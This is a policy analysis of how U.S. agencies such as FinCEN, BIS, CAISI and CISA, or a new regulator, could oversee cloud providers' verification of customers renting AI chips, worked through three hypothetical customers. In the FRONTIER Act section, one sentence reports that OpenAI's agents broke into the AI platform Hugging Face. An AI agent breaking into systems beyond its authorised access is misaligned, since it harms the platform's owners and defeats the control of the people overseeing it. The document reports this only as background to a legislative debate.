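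The rules would probably miss customer A, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The Act defines a domestic financial institution by its actions in the United States, and A rents its 400 chips in Malaysia, so the rules would probably miss A even if an American company owned the data center. A's dollar payments may pass through a bank in New York, but the bank would not find it unusual for a technology company to pay for computing.

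FinCEN can cut foreign institutions off from American banks, as it did to Cambodia's Huione Group in October 2025. But it must first find that the institution is a primary money laundering concern, and A's data center only rents out chips. BIS can threaten the data center's supply of chips, which is more relevant to its business.

Customer B, the Delaware company with hidden foreign owners, is the best argument for involving FinCEN. Both the cloud provider and B's bank would get the name of the American front man and could generally accept B's statement that he owns the company. The ownership register would not show the real owners, because B no longer has to file.

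However, B's bank can see who sends the money for its 3,000 chips, which cost about $39 million for six months. If large transfers arrive from an unknown company in Hong Kong, the bank may file a SAR. The cloud provider may file another about a little-known company with no obvious income that is renting thousands of chips. FinCEN would hold both reports, and none of the other candidate agencies has a similar collection. FinCEN could then ask a foreign counterpart about the sender through the Egmont Group, a network of 182 national financial intelligence units. It made 539 requests to counterparts this way in the 2025 fiscal year. Hong Kong belongs to the group, although mainland China has long stayed out.

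B's owners could defeat this by investing through an American private fund. Until 2028 at the earliest, the fund's adviser has no general duty under the Act to run an anti-money-laundering program or report suspicious activity. Filing a report also doesn't stop a customer from renting chips. The provider would have up to 30 days to file, someone would have to read the report and connect it to the bank's, and another agency would have to find a law that B had broken, since foreign ownership of a company that rents chips in Virginia is not an offense. B could finish its six-month training run in the meantime.

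The Act applies regardless of nationality, so FinCEN could cover Customer C, the American who seems to be building hacking tools, while BIS cannot. But Treasury would have to drop the dollar threshold that applies to banks. If C rents eight chips for a day at $3 per chip per hour, the bill is $576, far below the $5,000 at which a bank must normally report.

If the filing trigger were different, a victim's complaint or odd network traffic could lead the provider to file a SAR. Officials at the FBI and hundreds of other agencies could then find the report by searching C's name. Some might be investigating the same attacks, and a verified identity would save them weeks.

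The provider could also ask C for an explanation before deciding whether to file. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that banks may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction, as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists. If C showed a contract with a client who wants its defenses tested, the provider might decide not to file. If it files anyway, to be safe, C will have no way to learn about the report or correct it. Courts have long let the government collect bank records with few restrictions, but they might not treat a cloud customer's records the same way.

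## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the split between expertise and enforcement

FinCEN has no examiners who can tell from a provider's records what a customer is doing with the chips it rents, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has more expertise in chips than in AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, but it can't require a company to do anything.

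### A small office without legal powers

The Biden administration announced the center in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". Since President Trump's September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence", it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents still call it CAISI.

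NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list of duties almost word for word. The center helps industry write voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and runs unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries. Neither the list nor the page gives it power to demand information, inspect a company or impose a penalty. One of its duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which would be in tension with helping to regulate American companies at home.

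Congress has not passed a law creating the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so CAISI has no more power than NIST. NIST mostly writes standards that others choose to adopt. Its one compulsory power, under a 2002 law, lets its investigators enter the site of a building collapse and subpoena evidence, though they can't punish anyone. Congress could give CAISI a similar power.

CAISI has few resources even for its present work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee costs $250,000, that budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Commerce hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and a Commerce spokesperson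 told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, because the developer has published it for download. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026 and later tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It needs the developers' agreement to test American models before release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. NIST added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

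Members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, according to ABC News. The center still publishes guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the center's draft advice for measuring how much AI helps people with tasks they could not otherwise do.

### What CAISI could add to customer verification

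Any scheme aimed at large customers needs a threshold above which providers must make closer checks. The best-known threshold, 10²⁶ operations, comes from President Biden's 2023 order and is already old. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch models of a particular ability would have to fall to an eighth of its original value in two years. Customer A's 400 chips would need three and a half years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations, but just over five months to perform an eighth as many.

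A threshold that falls like this would soon cover a great many customers. One that rises with the leading developers' spending would stay manageable, but it would miss smaller developers whose models are as capable as the ones that worried officials two years earlier. CAISI could help officials choose because it tests what models can do. It could compare its test results with estimates of the computing used to develop each model and, unlike BIS alone, work out roughly how much computing it now takes to produce a model that can, for example, break into a company network unaided.

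CAISI could also study how to recognize training from a provider's records. Large training runs keep chips steadily busy, with constant traffic among all of them. When a company runs a finished chatbot, the load tends to rise and fall with its users' daily activity, and most of the traffic stays within small groups of chips. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work looks like running a chatbot.

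NIST has long tested companies' face recognition software by running it on photographs the companies have never seen and publishing the error rates. It could test software designed to detect AI training in the same way. This would answer the complaint by Heim and colleagues that researchers have mostly tested such software on their own computing jobs, but only if providers contributed records of real customers' work, which those customers might oppose.

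The third contribution would be advice on particular cases. An official investigating a suspicious account could ask CAISI whether the customer's explanation fits its hardware and usage, and what to ask the customer next. For instance, a biotechnology company that says it is simulating proteins would have little reason to run one synchronized job across 3,000 chips for two months.

CAISI has no experience as a regulator. It has never checked a customer's identity, traced a company's owners, collected legally required reports, or punished anyone. In September 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring AI developers to report regularly on large training runs. It planned to send the reports to BIS, even though the AI Safety Institute was in the same department and had the staff to understand them.

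CAISI's expertise would also help with only some customers. Customer A's provider needs to know that A's parent company is Chinese, and expertise in testing models would not help it find that out. Customer C is using a few machines to write what may be hacking tools. CAISI could explain what AI can contribute to such tools, but it could not tell the provider whether C has a client's permission to use them.

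### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump gave the most sensitive model testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

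The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The three agencies must consult several offices on the overall design, including Commerce, acting through NIST's director. The order does not list NIST among the officials the NSA must consult about individual models.

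The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This stops agencies from using the order as a legal basis for licensing, but it doesn't take away powers they have under other laws, and it can't bind Congress. The clause also concerns the development and release of models, so it is no obstacle to customer verification, which would require finding out who is renting chips but wouldn't require anyone to get permission for a model. A rule that made customers wait for approval before a large training run would be much closer to what the order disclaims.

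The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI can still lead on biological and chemical weapons risks. It can also keep testing Chinese models and writing public guidance, which a classified program is poorly suited to do. But an agency that wanted to know whether a cloud customer's model had dangerous hacking capabilities would now have reason to ask the NSA first. The NSA would also have access to intelligence about the customer, which CAISI's unclassified work does not provide.

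The framework itself is mostly secret. In August the White House said that it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the records (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government still had not published the framework that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

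On September 15, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages in the lawsuit, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The full framework does not seem to have come out by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes a question about where developers train their models, which would be the natural link to cloud providers.

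Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in the ABC News story worry that politics could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think a closer connection could bring more money and influence. Both could be true, but the risk of political interference matters for customer verification because a company accused based on CAISI's analysis would want to know that engineers had reached the conclusion themselves.

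### Proposals to write CAISI into law

Congress has several proposals that would give the center a legal footing or make NIST's AI standards count for more.

| Proposal | Progress | Powers | Cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | House Science Committee approved it in June 2026 | Voluntary testing agreements; no power to regulate or enforce | No mention of cloud customers |
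| S. 3952, Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | Introduced February 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee | Voluntary testing standards | Not among its stated purposes |
| FRONTIER Act | Sponsors' allies were seeking a committee vote in August 2026 | An apparent forerunner would put CAISI into law and add safety provisions for advanced models | None in published summaries of that draft |
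| Senator Cantwell's framework | Six principles from October 2026, with no bill text | NIST standards, continuous testing and audits; penalties undecided | None in published summaries |

The House bill is the most detailed. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and let it run classified as well as unclassified tests. Classified testing would help with a customer like B, because it would give the center a clearer reason to employ people with security clearances. The bill states that it gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

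The bill's confidentiality clause would matter more to cloud oversight. If a company that can develop or evaluate advanced AI shares information with the center under the bill, no government, federal or local, may use it to regulate that company's related activities. Such companies include Microsoft and Google, two of the largest cloud providers. If Microsoft showed the center usage records from a suspicious account, BIS could not use them in a case against Microsoft for careless customer checks. The wording seems to let BIS use them against the customer, but a cautious lawyer at the center might well refuse to pass them on.

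The center's funding would remain modest under the bill, which the committee approved unanimously at $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say what the right amount was. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. The sponsors may not regard the center's present limits as permanent, since the bill would allow the commerce secretary to study whether to move the center out of NIST and what further authority it should have.

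The U.S. Senate's *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026) has a Republican sponsor, Todd Young of Indiana, and its cosponsors include Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The bill puts the center under a heading for "voluntary" standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a draft from April, also has a section on the center.

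The FRONTIER Act seems to have grown out of a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which Kelley covered in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the bill to include language on containing AI models. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that he was pressing for a committee vote in September.

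Cantwell's framework goes furthest. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for the most advanced models, the government and outside groups would test them continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. A committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal but left the enforcement mechanism for later negotiations. The framework would therefore make the standards legally binding without yet giving an agency the job of enforcing them. The published principles are about developers, but such a law could also include duties for cloud providers, since the government can't enforce a safety standard against a developer it doesn't know exists.

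### One agency's standards, another agency's penalties

CAISI doesn't need enforcement powers if another agency is willing to enforce the standards it writes. NIST already works this way with the Pentagon. In 2015, NIST published a catalog of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. NIST can't make defense contractors follow the catalog, but the Pentagon can because it writes their contracts, and it told them to comply by the end of 2017.

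For years, contractors mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they weren't consistently applying the required protections. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in 2021, but a consultant it hired the next year put the score at −142. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a Justice Department case. The Pentagon created a certification program and began writing it into contracts in November 2025, ten years after NIST published the catalog.

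NIST revised its requirements in May 2024, but the Pentagon told contractors to keep following the previous version, which they had built their systems around. Keeping the old version was reasonable for rules on passwords and access logs, which change slowly, but the same approach would work badly for a computing threshold. If an enforcement agency kept an 18-month-old threshold while the computing needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the threshold would be nearly five times too high.

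A split between CAISI and BIS would have one advantage over the split between NIST and the Pentagon, because CAISI and BIS are both in the Commerce Department and one secretary could settle their disputes. The 2025 statement on CAISI also already promises regular collaboration with BIS. The disadvantage is that BIS would have less leverage. Defense contractors accept the Pentagon's terms because they want its money, but a cloud provider renting out chips in Virginia may need nothing from BIS. BIS would have to rely on a license, or on a new law such as a version of the Remote Access Security Act that covered companies like B.

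The Pentagon's assessors check a company against a published list of requirements. A cloud regulator would also need to find out about individual customers while they were still renting computing power, so CAISI would have to do casework as well as write standards.

### How the two could divide the case of customer B

Customer B is the Delaware company whose hidden foreign owners rent 3,000 chips in Virginia. Suppose that Congress has let BIS require reports on large rentals inside the United States, with BIS as lead agency and CAISI as its technical adviser. The case could run like this:

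1. CAISI recommends a threshold. Providers should report any customer whose chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at full speed, which takes about 570 of Nvidia's B200s. BIS puts the figure into a regulation. B is well above it.
2. The provider reports B to BIS, with the name of its American front man and its stated purpose, a customer service chatbot.
3. BIS finds B's papers in order. It sends the usage records to CAISI without B's name.
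4. CAISI finds a steady load day and night and constant traffic among all 3,000 chips, and concludes that B is probably training a model. At 40 percent of peak speed, six months would give B about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4.
5. BIS asks B to explain itself. If the regulation makes customers certify their purpose, B has filed a false certification, and BIS can act on that without proving who owns B.

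The last step is the main benefit of the split. Each of the other approaches so far depends on someone finding B's owners, whom B has taken care to hide, but B can't easily hide what its chips are doing. B could still tell the truth about its chips and lie only about its owners. Training a model is legal, and thousands of honest startups would like to rent 3,000 chips. If B had declared from the start that it was training a model, CAISI's analysis would have confirmed the declaration and BIS would have had no reason to look further.

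The case could also stall between the two agencies. CAISI would have no deadline for answering BIS unless a regulation or written agreement set one, and its staff of perhaps 40 people has other work. If the provider took 15 days to report, as the 2024 proposal allowed for training reports, and CAISI and BIS took 30 days each, B would be 75 days into a six-month run before anyone acted. BIS could shorten this by borrowing CAISI engineers for a year at a time, or by hiring its own and asking CAISI only about hard cases.

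CAISI's answer might also be too uncertain to justify enforcement. If B were using reinforcement learning, an honest engineer might report a 70 percent chance that B was training a model, which would be enough for BIS to ask questions but a weak basis for cutting off a paying customer. Intelligence officials might know who owns B when CAISI, working with unclassified records, did not, and BIS might be unable to tell CAISI why the account mattered. CAISI would then treat B as one ambiguous case among many.

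CAISI would have a reason to avoid this work, because its access to unreleased American models depends on goodwill from companies that include Microsoft and Google's AI laboratory. If its analysis led BIS to fine one of those companies for missing B, the others could become less willing to submit their models for testing. This is the best argument for keeping CAISI out of enforcement, and the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363 follows the same reasoning. The drawback is that CAISI's engineers, who see the most, would have the least freedom to tell BIS what they find.

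Limiting CAISI to thresholds, test methods and anonymous records would protect most of that goodwill. BIS would then decide which accounts to investigate, question the customers and defend its decisions in court, as it does in export cases. BIS would still need a few engineers of its own, because without them it would have to accept or ignore CAISI's advice without being able to judge it.

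## CISA and voluntary partnership with cloud providers

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, relies on companies' goodwill at least as much as CAISI does, and it already works with the largest cloud providers. Michael LoSapio, President Trump's November 2026 nominee to run the agency, called it "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

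### How CISA works with companies

Much of CISA's work for companies is warning them about cyberattacks. In its Automated Indicator Sharing program, a company connects a server to CISA's and receives indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. Companies can also send indicators, but most come from government agencies, and some come from classified operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

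CISA also publishes advisories with the FBI, the NSA and foreign governments. Each one describes how a group of hackers works and what traces it leaves. An August 2025 advisory, for example, explained how Chinese state hackers used rented servers and hijacked routers to get into telephone networks.

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to work more closely with companies, and Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft were among the first members. Company engineers and officials use it to share information during emergencies. The providers can see traffic across millions of machines, and CISA can tell them what the government has learned about who is behind it.

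CISA can sometimes persuade cloud providers to change their practices. In 2023 Chinese hackers read senior officials' email in Microsoft's cloud, and the State Department noticed only because it paid extra for detailed activity logs. After talks with CISA, Microsoft agreed to give more customers those logs for free. But Microsoft was under heavy public criticism, and a little-known hosting company would feel less pressure.

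CISA has already recommended a form of customer verification. In November 2025 it joined the NSA, the FBI and foreign agencies in advising internet service providers to collect verified identity and contact details from new customers. The advice is voluntary and concerns "bulletproof" hosting companies, which knowingly rent servers to criminals.

### Why a company tells a partner more

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency, protects companies from most lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing information about threats. The public can't obtain that information through records requests. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege and that the law limits the government's use of the information for regulatory enforcement.

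Suppose a provider discovers that a customer attacked a hospital from servers rented with a stolen credit card, and that the provider's sales staff had ignored two warnings. If CISA is only a partner, the provider can send it the attacker's IP addresses within hours. If CISA can also fine providers for careless verification, the provider's lawyers will first want to check whether the report admits a violation, so it will probably arrive later and leave out the two warnings.

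The voluntary system has not produced a large amount of information, however. The department's inspector general found that the number of indicators CISA shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency stopped contributing. In *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, the law firm Wiley attributes weak participation to companies' worries about liability, the narrow range of information the law covers, and how little useful information the government sends back. Companies' goodwill is therefore worth protecting, but CISA would lose less by becoming a regulator than its descriptions of its partnerships suggest.

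The law is also poorly suited to customer verification. Before sharing information, a company must remove any personal information that isn't directly related to a threat. A provider could send CISA the address behind an attack, and probably the name on the account if it was confident that the customer was the attacker. It could not use the law to send a list of foreign customers and their owners. However, the law does let companies share threat indicators despite other statutes, probably including the Stored Communications Act, which the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the 2024 training reports would breach.

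The law expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. It expired again on January 30, 2026, and a funding bill restored it on February 3, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026). It is now due to expire on December 11.

In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension of the information sharing law in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version includes one, but the Senate version doesn't. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long extension to come with limits on CISA, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech. Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

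### The chemical facility program

CISA has a narrow subpoena power that it uses to find and warn the owners of vulnerable equipment. Its only other experience of compelling private companies comes from two efforts, one that ended in 2023 and one that has barely begun.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards began in 2007, and CISA inherited them when Congress created the agency in 2018. Any site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to fill in an online questionnaire. Officials used the answers to identify high-risk sites, about 3,200 of them by 2023. Each had to write a security plan, get it approved and admit inspectors. A cloud scheme could work similarly, with a threshold based on the amount of computing.

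High-risk sites also had to check the people who could get near the chemicals. They verified identities and criminal records themselves, but only the government could check for terrorist ties, so sites sent CISA names and dates of birth to compare with the federal terrorist watch list. If a name matched, CISA could alert the police without telling the site. By the time the program ended, sites were submitting about 9,000 names a month, and it had found more than ten people with suspected terrorist ties.

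This method would be useful for checking cloud customers. A provider could collect the names of a customer's owners, and the government could compare them with lists that it can't show the provider. But customer B, the Delaware company with hidden foreign owners, has given the name of an American front man. Unless intelligence officers had already put him on a list, the comparison would find nothing.

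The program also depended on sites reporting themselves. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The depot held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but its operator had never filled in the questionnaire, and the department didn't know about the site. The same month, the Government Accountability Office estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review the security plans they already had. The reviews later sped up, but an agency that took on cloud providers with a small staff might well start just as slowly.

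The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Before the lapse, CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third found at least one security gap. Since the lapse, it has been able to help only sites that ask, and Congress doesn't seem to have revived the program. The Senate text of the Remote Access Security Act would expire after ten years, so its authority could lapse in the same way.

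CISA still held the program's records after it lapsed. In January 2024, six months later, hackers got into the online system that stored the sites' questionnaires, security plans and workers' details. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it had to warn the sites that they might have. Critics of the 2024 cloud proposal feared that providers' identity files would attract hackers, and a central government file would be an even more attractive target.

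### Incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organizations to report a serious cyberattack to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

None of this is in force yet. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. For now, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA.

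The 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations. It would apply to any organization in a critical infrastructure sector that is larger than a small business, plus smaller ones that meet special criteria. The large cloud providers would easily qualify. CISA expected about 210,000 reports by 2033, fewer than FinCEN receives in three weeks. The final number may be lower, because many commenters asked for a narrower scope and better alignment with the dozens of other federal reporting rules.

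The penalties are mild. CISA can't fine a company that doesn't report. It must first ask for the information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Justice Department can sue, and a judge can hold the company in contempt. Lying in a report is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The proposal would also let CISA refer offenders to the officials who bar companies from federal contracts, which is a serious threat to a cloud provider that sells to the government.

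The law generally bars regulators from using an incident report as a basis for action against the company that filed it. But if CISA has to subpoena a company, it may pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors. Companies therefore have a reason to report early, even though the penalties for not reporting are weak.

A cloud provider would have to report a serious breach of its own systems, but not a customer who rented its machines to attack somebody else, because the provider isn't the victim of that attack. So even when the rule takes effect, it won't require reports about customers like C, the American who seems to be building hacking tools.

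### CISA's present capacity

CISA has lost about a third of its staff since President Trump returned to office. At LoSapio's hearing on November 19, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, said the past year's cuts came to 1,000 people and $385 million, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). If the one-third and 1,000-person figures describe the same cuts, CISA has more than 2,000 people left.

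CISA is trying to rebuild its workforce. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearance in September. But Clark and Mannix (2026) report in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million, which could mean 900 more layoffs. That would be more than three times the number of prospective hires.

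CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February, and an earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, has dropped out since then. The current nominee, LoSapio, may not be confirmed soon either. Senators Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, plan to place holds on the nomination over LoSapio's remarks about the January 6 attack on the Capitol, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

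CISA is still several times the size of FinCEN and much larger than CAISI, but it is less clear whether its leaders would want a new regulatory role. An October strategy commits CISA to a year-long review of its services and a sharper focus on threats to critical infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). In November, Andersen gave senior staff three priorities: partnerships, risk assessments and action on systemic problems (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*).

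The White House may not want CISA to take the job either. It gave CISA a part in the classified testing of AI models in June, but in October *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no role for CISA in the government's newest AI security project.

### Customers A, B and C

CISA would be most useful in assessing customer C. Its staff know how attackers use rented servers, for example as relays that they abandon once security companies block the address, and can tell a provider whether C's traffic resembles a known campaign. CISA also coordinates the repair of software flaws that researchers report to it, so its staff might recognize C as a legitimate security professional.

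CISA could do little about customer A, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. Because A isn't attacking anyone, CISA has no particular reason to study who owns it or how many chips it rents. CISA also can't license or forbid the rental, and it has no authority over a Malaysian data center.

CISA would have even less evidence about Customer B. B is using 3,000 chips in Virginia to train a model, so there is no victim to call for help and no malicious traffic for the provider to notice. If B later used the model to break into American companies, CISA might trace the attacks back to B's account, but by then the training would be over.

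### Receiving reports without leading

CISA therefore looks like a poor lead agency, since it would need new powers that could damage its partnerships. It seems better suited to receiving providers' reports of suspected hacking by their customers, while another agency writes and enforces the verification rules.

Victims and cloud providers each hold part of the evidence about an attack, and CISA is the only candidate that regularly hears from both. Suppose three hospitals report attacks to CISA within 72 hours and include the addresses the attacks came from. The addresses belong to customer C's provider, so CISA sends it the addresses and the exact times of the attacks. The provider needs the times because it often gives an address to a new customer after the old one leaves. If it traces all three attacks to C's account, it can close the account, and the FBI can get a subpoena for C's name.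 If the hospitals had hired C to test their defenses, they probably would not have reported an attack.

FinCEN's reports would help investigators more slowly, because users typically search them by person or company, and at this stage the investigators have only an address.

Congress could build largely on existing law. The Congressional Research Service mentions that lawmakers could require companies that gather a lot of threat information, such as cloud providers, to share it under the 2015 law. Congress could also follow CIRCIA's approach, protecting providers from regulatory action if they report a customer promptly but not if they wait for a subpoena.

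That bargain would weaken the lead agency. If BIS were in charge, it could not use a provider's report to show that the provider had checked its customers carelessly. The 2015 law may go further, because it bars the government from using shared information to regulate the lawful activities of any private party. Renting chips in Virginia is lawful, so B might invoke that protection. Congress would have to specify that the protection covers the provider that files the report, not the customer.

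Even with that change, providers might stop seeing CISA as a partner once it regularly passed reports to enforcement officials. The FBI already works closely with CISA without driving companies away, which suggests that companies will tolerate some cooperation of this kind. But companies and the FBI mostly see hackers as a common enemy, and a provider would have more reason to object to a report that lost it a customer as big as B.

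Most of what a verification scheme collects has nothing to do with hacking, which is the bigger difficulty. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie each reporting requirement to a particular public purpose. A report on a large chip rental serves a different purpose from a report on an attack. CISA could only forward the rental reports, and each handover would use up some of B's six months. Providers should probably send reports about ownership and large rentals straight to the lead agency, and send CISA only reports of suspected attacks. C's provider would then know which agency to contact, but someone would still have to notice when the same customer appeared in both sets of reports.

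## Proposals for a new federal AI regulator

Congress could create one regulator to receive every provider's reports on both American and foreign customers. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed new AI regulators or new powers for existing departments. Most proposals would regulate companies that develop AI models and place no duties on the cloud providers that rent them chips. Two proposals from 2024 would require providers to check their customers, and only one became a bill.

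| Proposal | Who would run it | Duty to verify cloud customers | Computing threshold | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | A new independent body | None | None stated | No amounts stated |
| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework, 2024 | One of four candidates | Vet customers and report large usage | Possibly the level in President Biden's 2023 order | None stated |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | A new office in Commerce | Verify foreign customers and report risky ones | None for customers | Up to $1 million a day |
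| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Energy Department | None, but the department must propose monitoring of cloud use | 10²⁶ operations, for developers | At least $1 million a day, for developers |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | A new under secretary of commerce | None in published summaries | 10²⁶ operations, for developers | Emergency orders to suspend a model |
| American AI Security Act, 2026 | National Security Agency (NSA) | None in published accounts | Not in published accounts | Not in published accounts |

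### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Senators Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) released a short framework for AI legislation in September 2023. It began with a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Developers of general-purpose models like GPT-4 would have needed a license. The framework would also have limited exports of AI technology to rival countries, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). But BIS did not treat renting out a chip as an export, so Chinese companies could have kept using American chips remotely.

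Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, supported the framework. Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling it "a strong and positive step". In May 2023 Microsoft had proposed that companies running AI data centers be required to know their customers, but the senators did not take up that idea.

The first proposal for a new federal AI regulator to address cloud customers was an April 2024 framework from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. It dealt only with extreme risks from the most advanced models. Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* lists these as biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear. Under AGORA's text of the *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), anyone selling or renting out a large amount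 of computing hardware for AI development would report large purchases and usage to the regulator. They would also vet their customers, "particularly with respect to foreign persons", which implies vetting Americans too.

The senators suggested borrowing the threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order, but that order contained two. One was a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the other was a data center able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 44,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A provider can see on the first day that a customer has ordered 44,000 chips, but it has to add up months of billing records to find out that a customer has used 10²⁶ operations.

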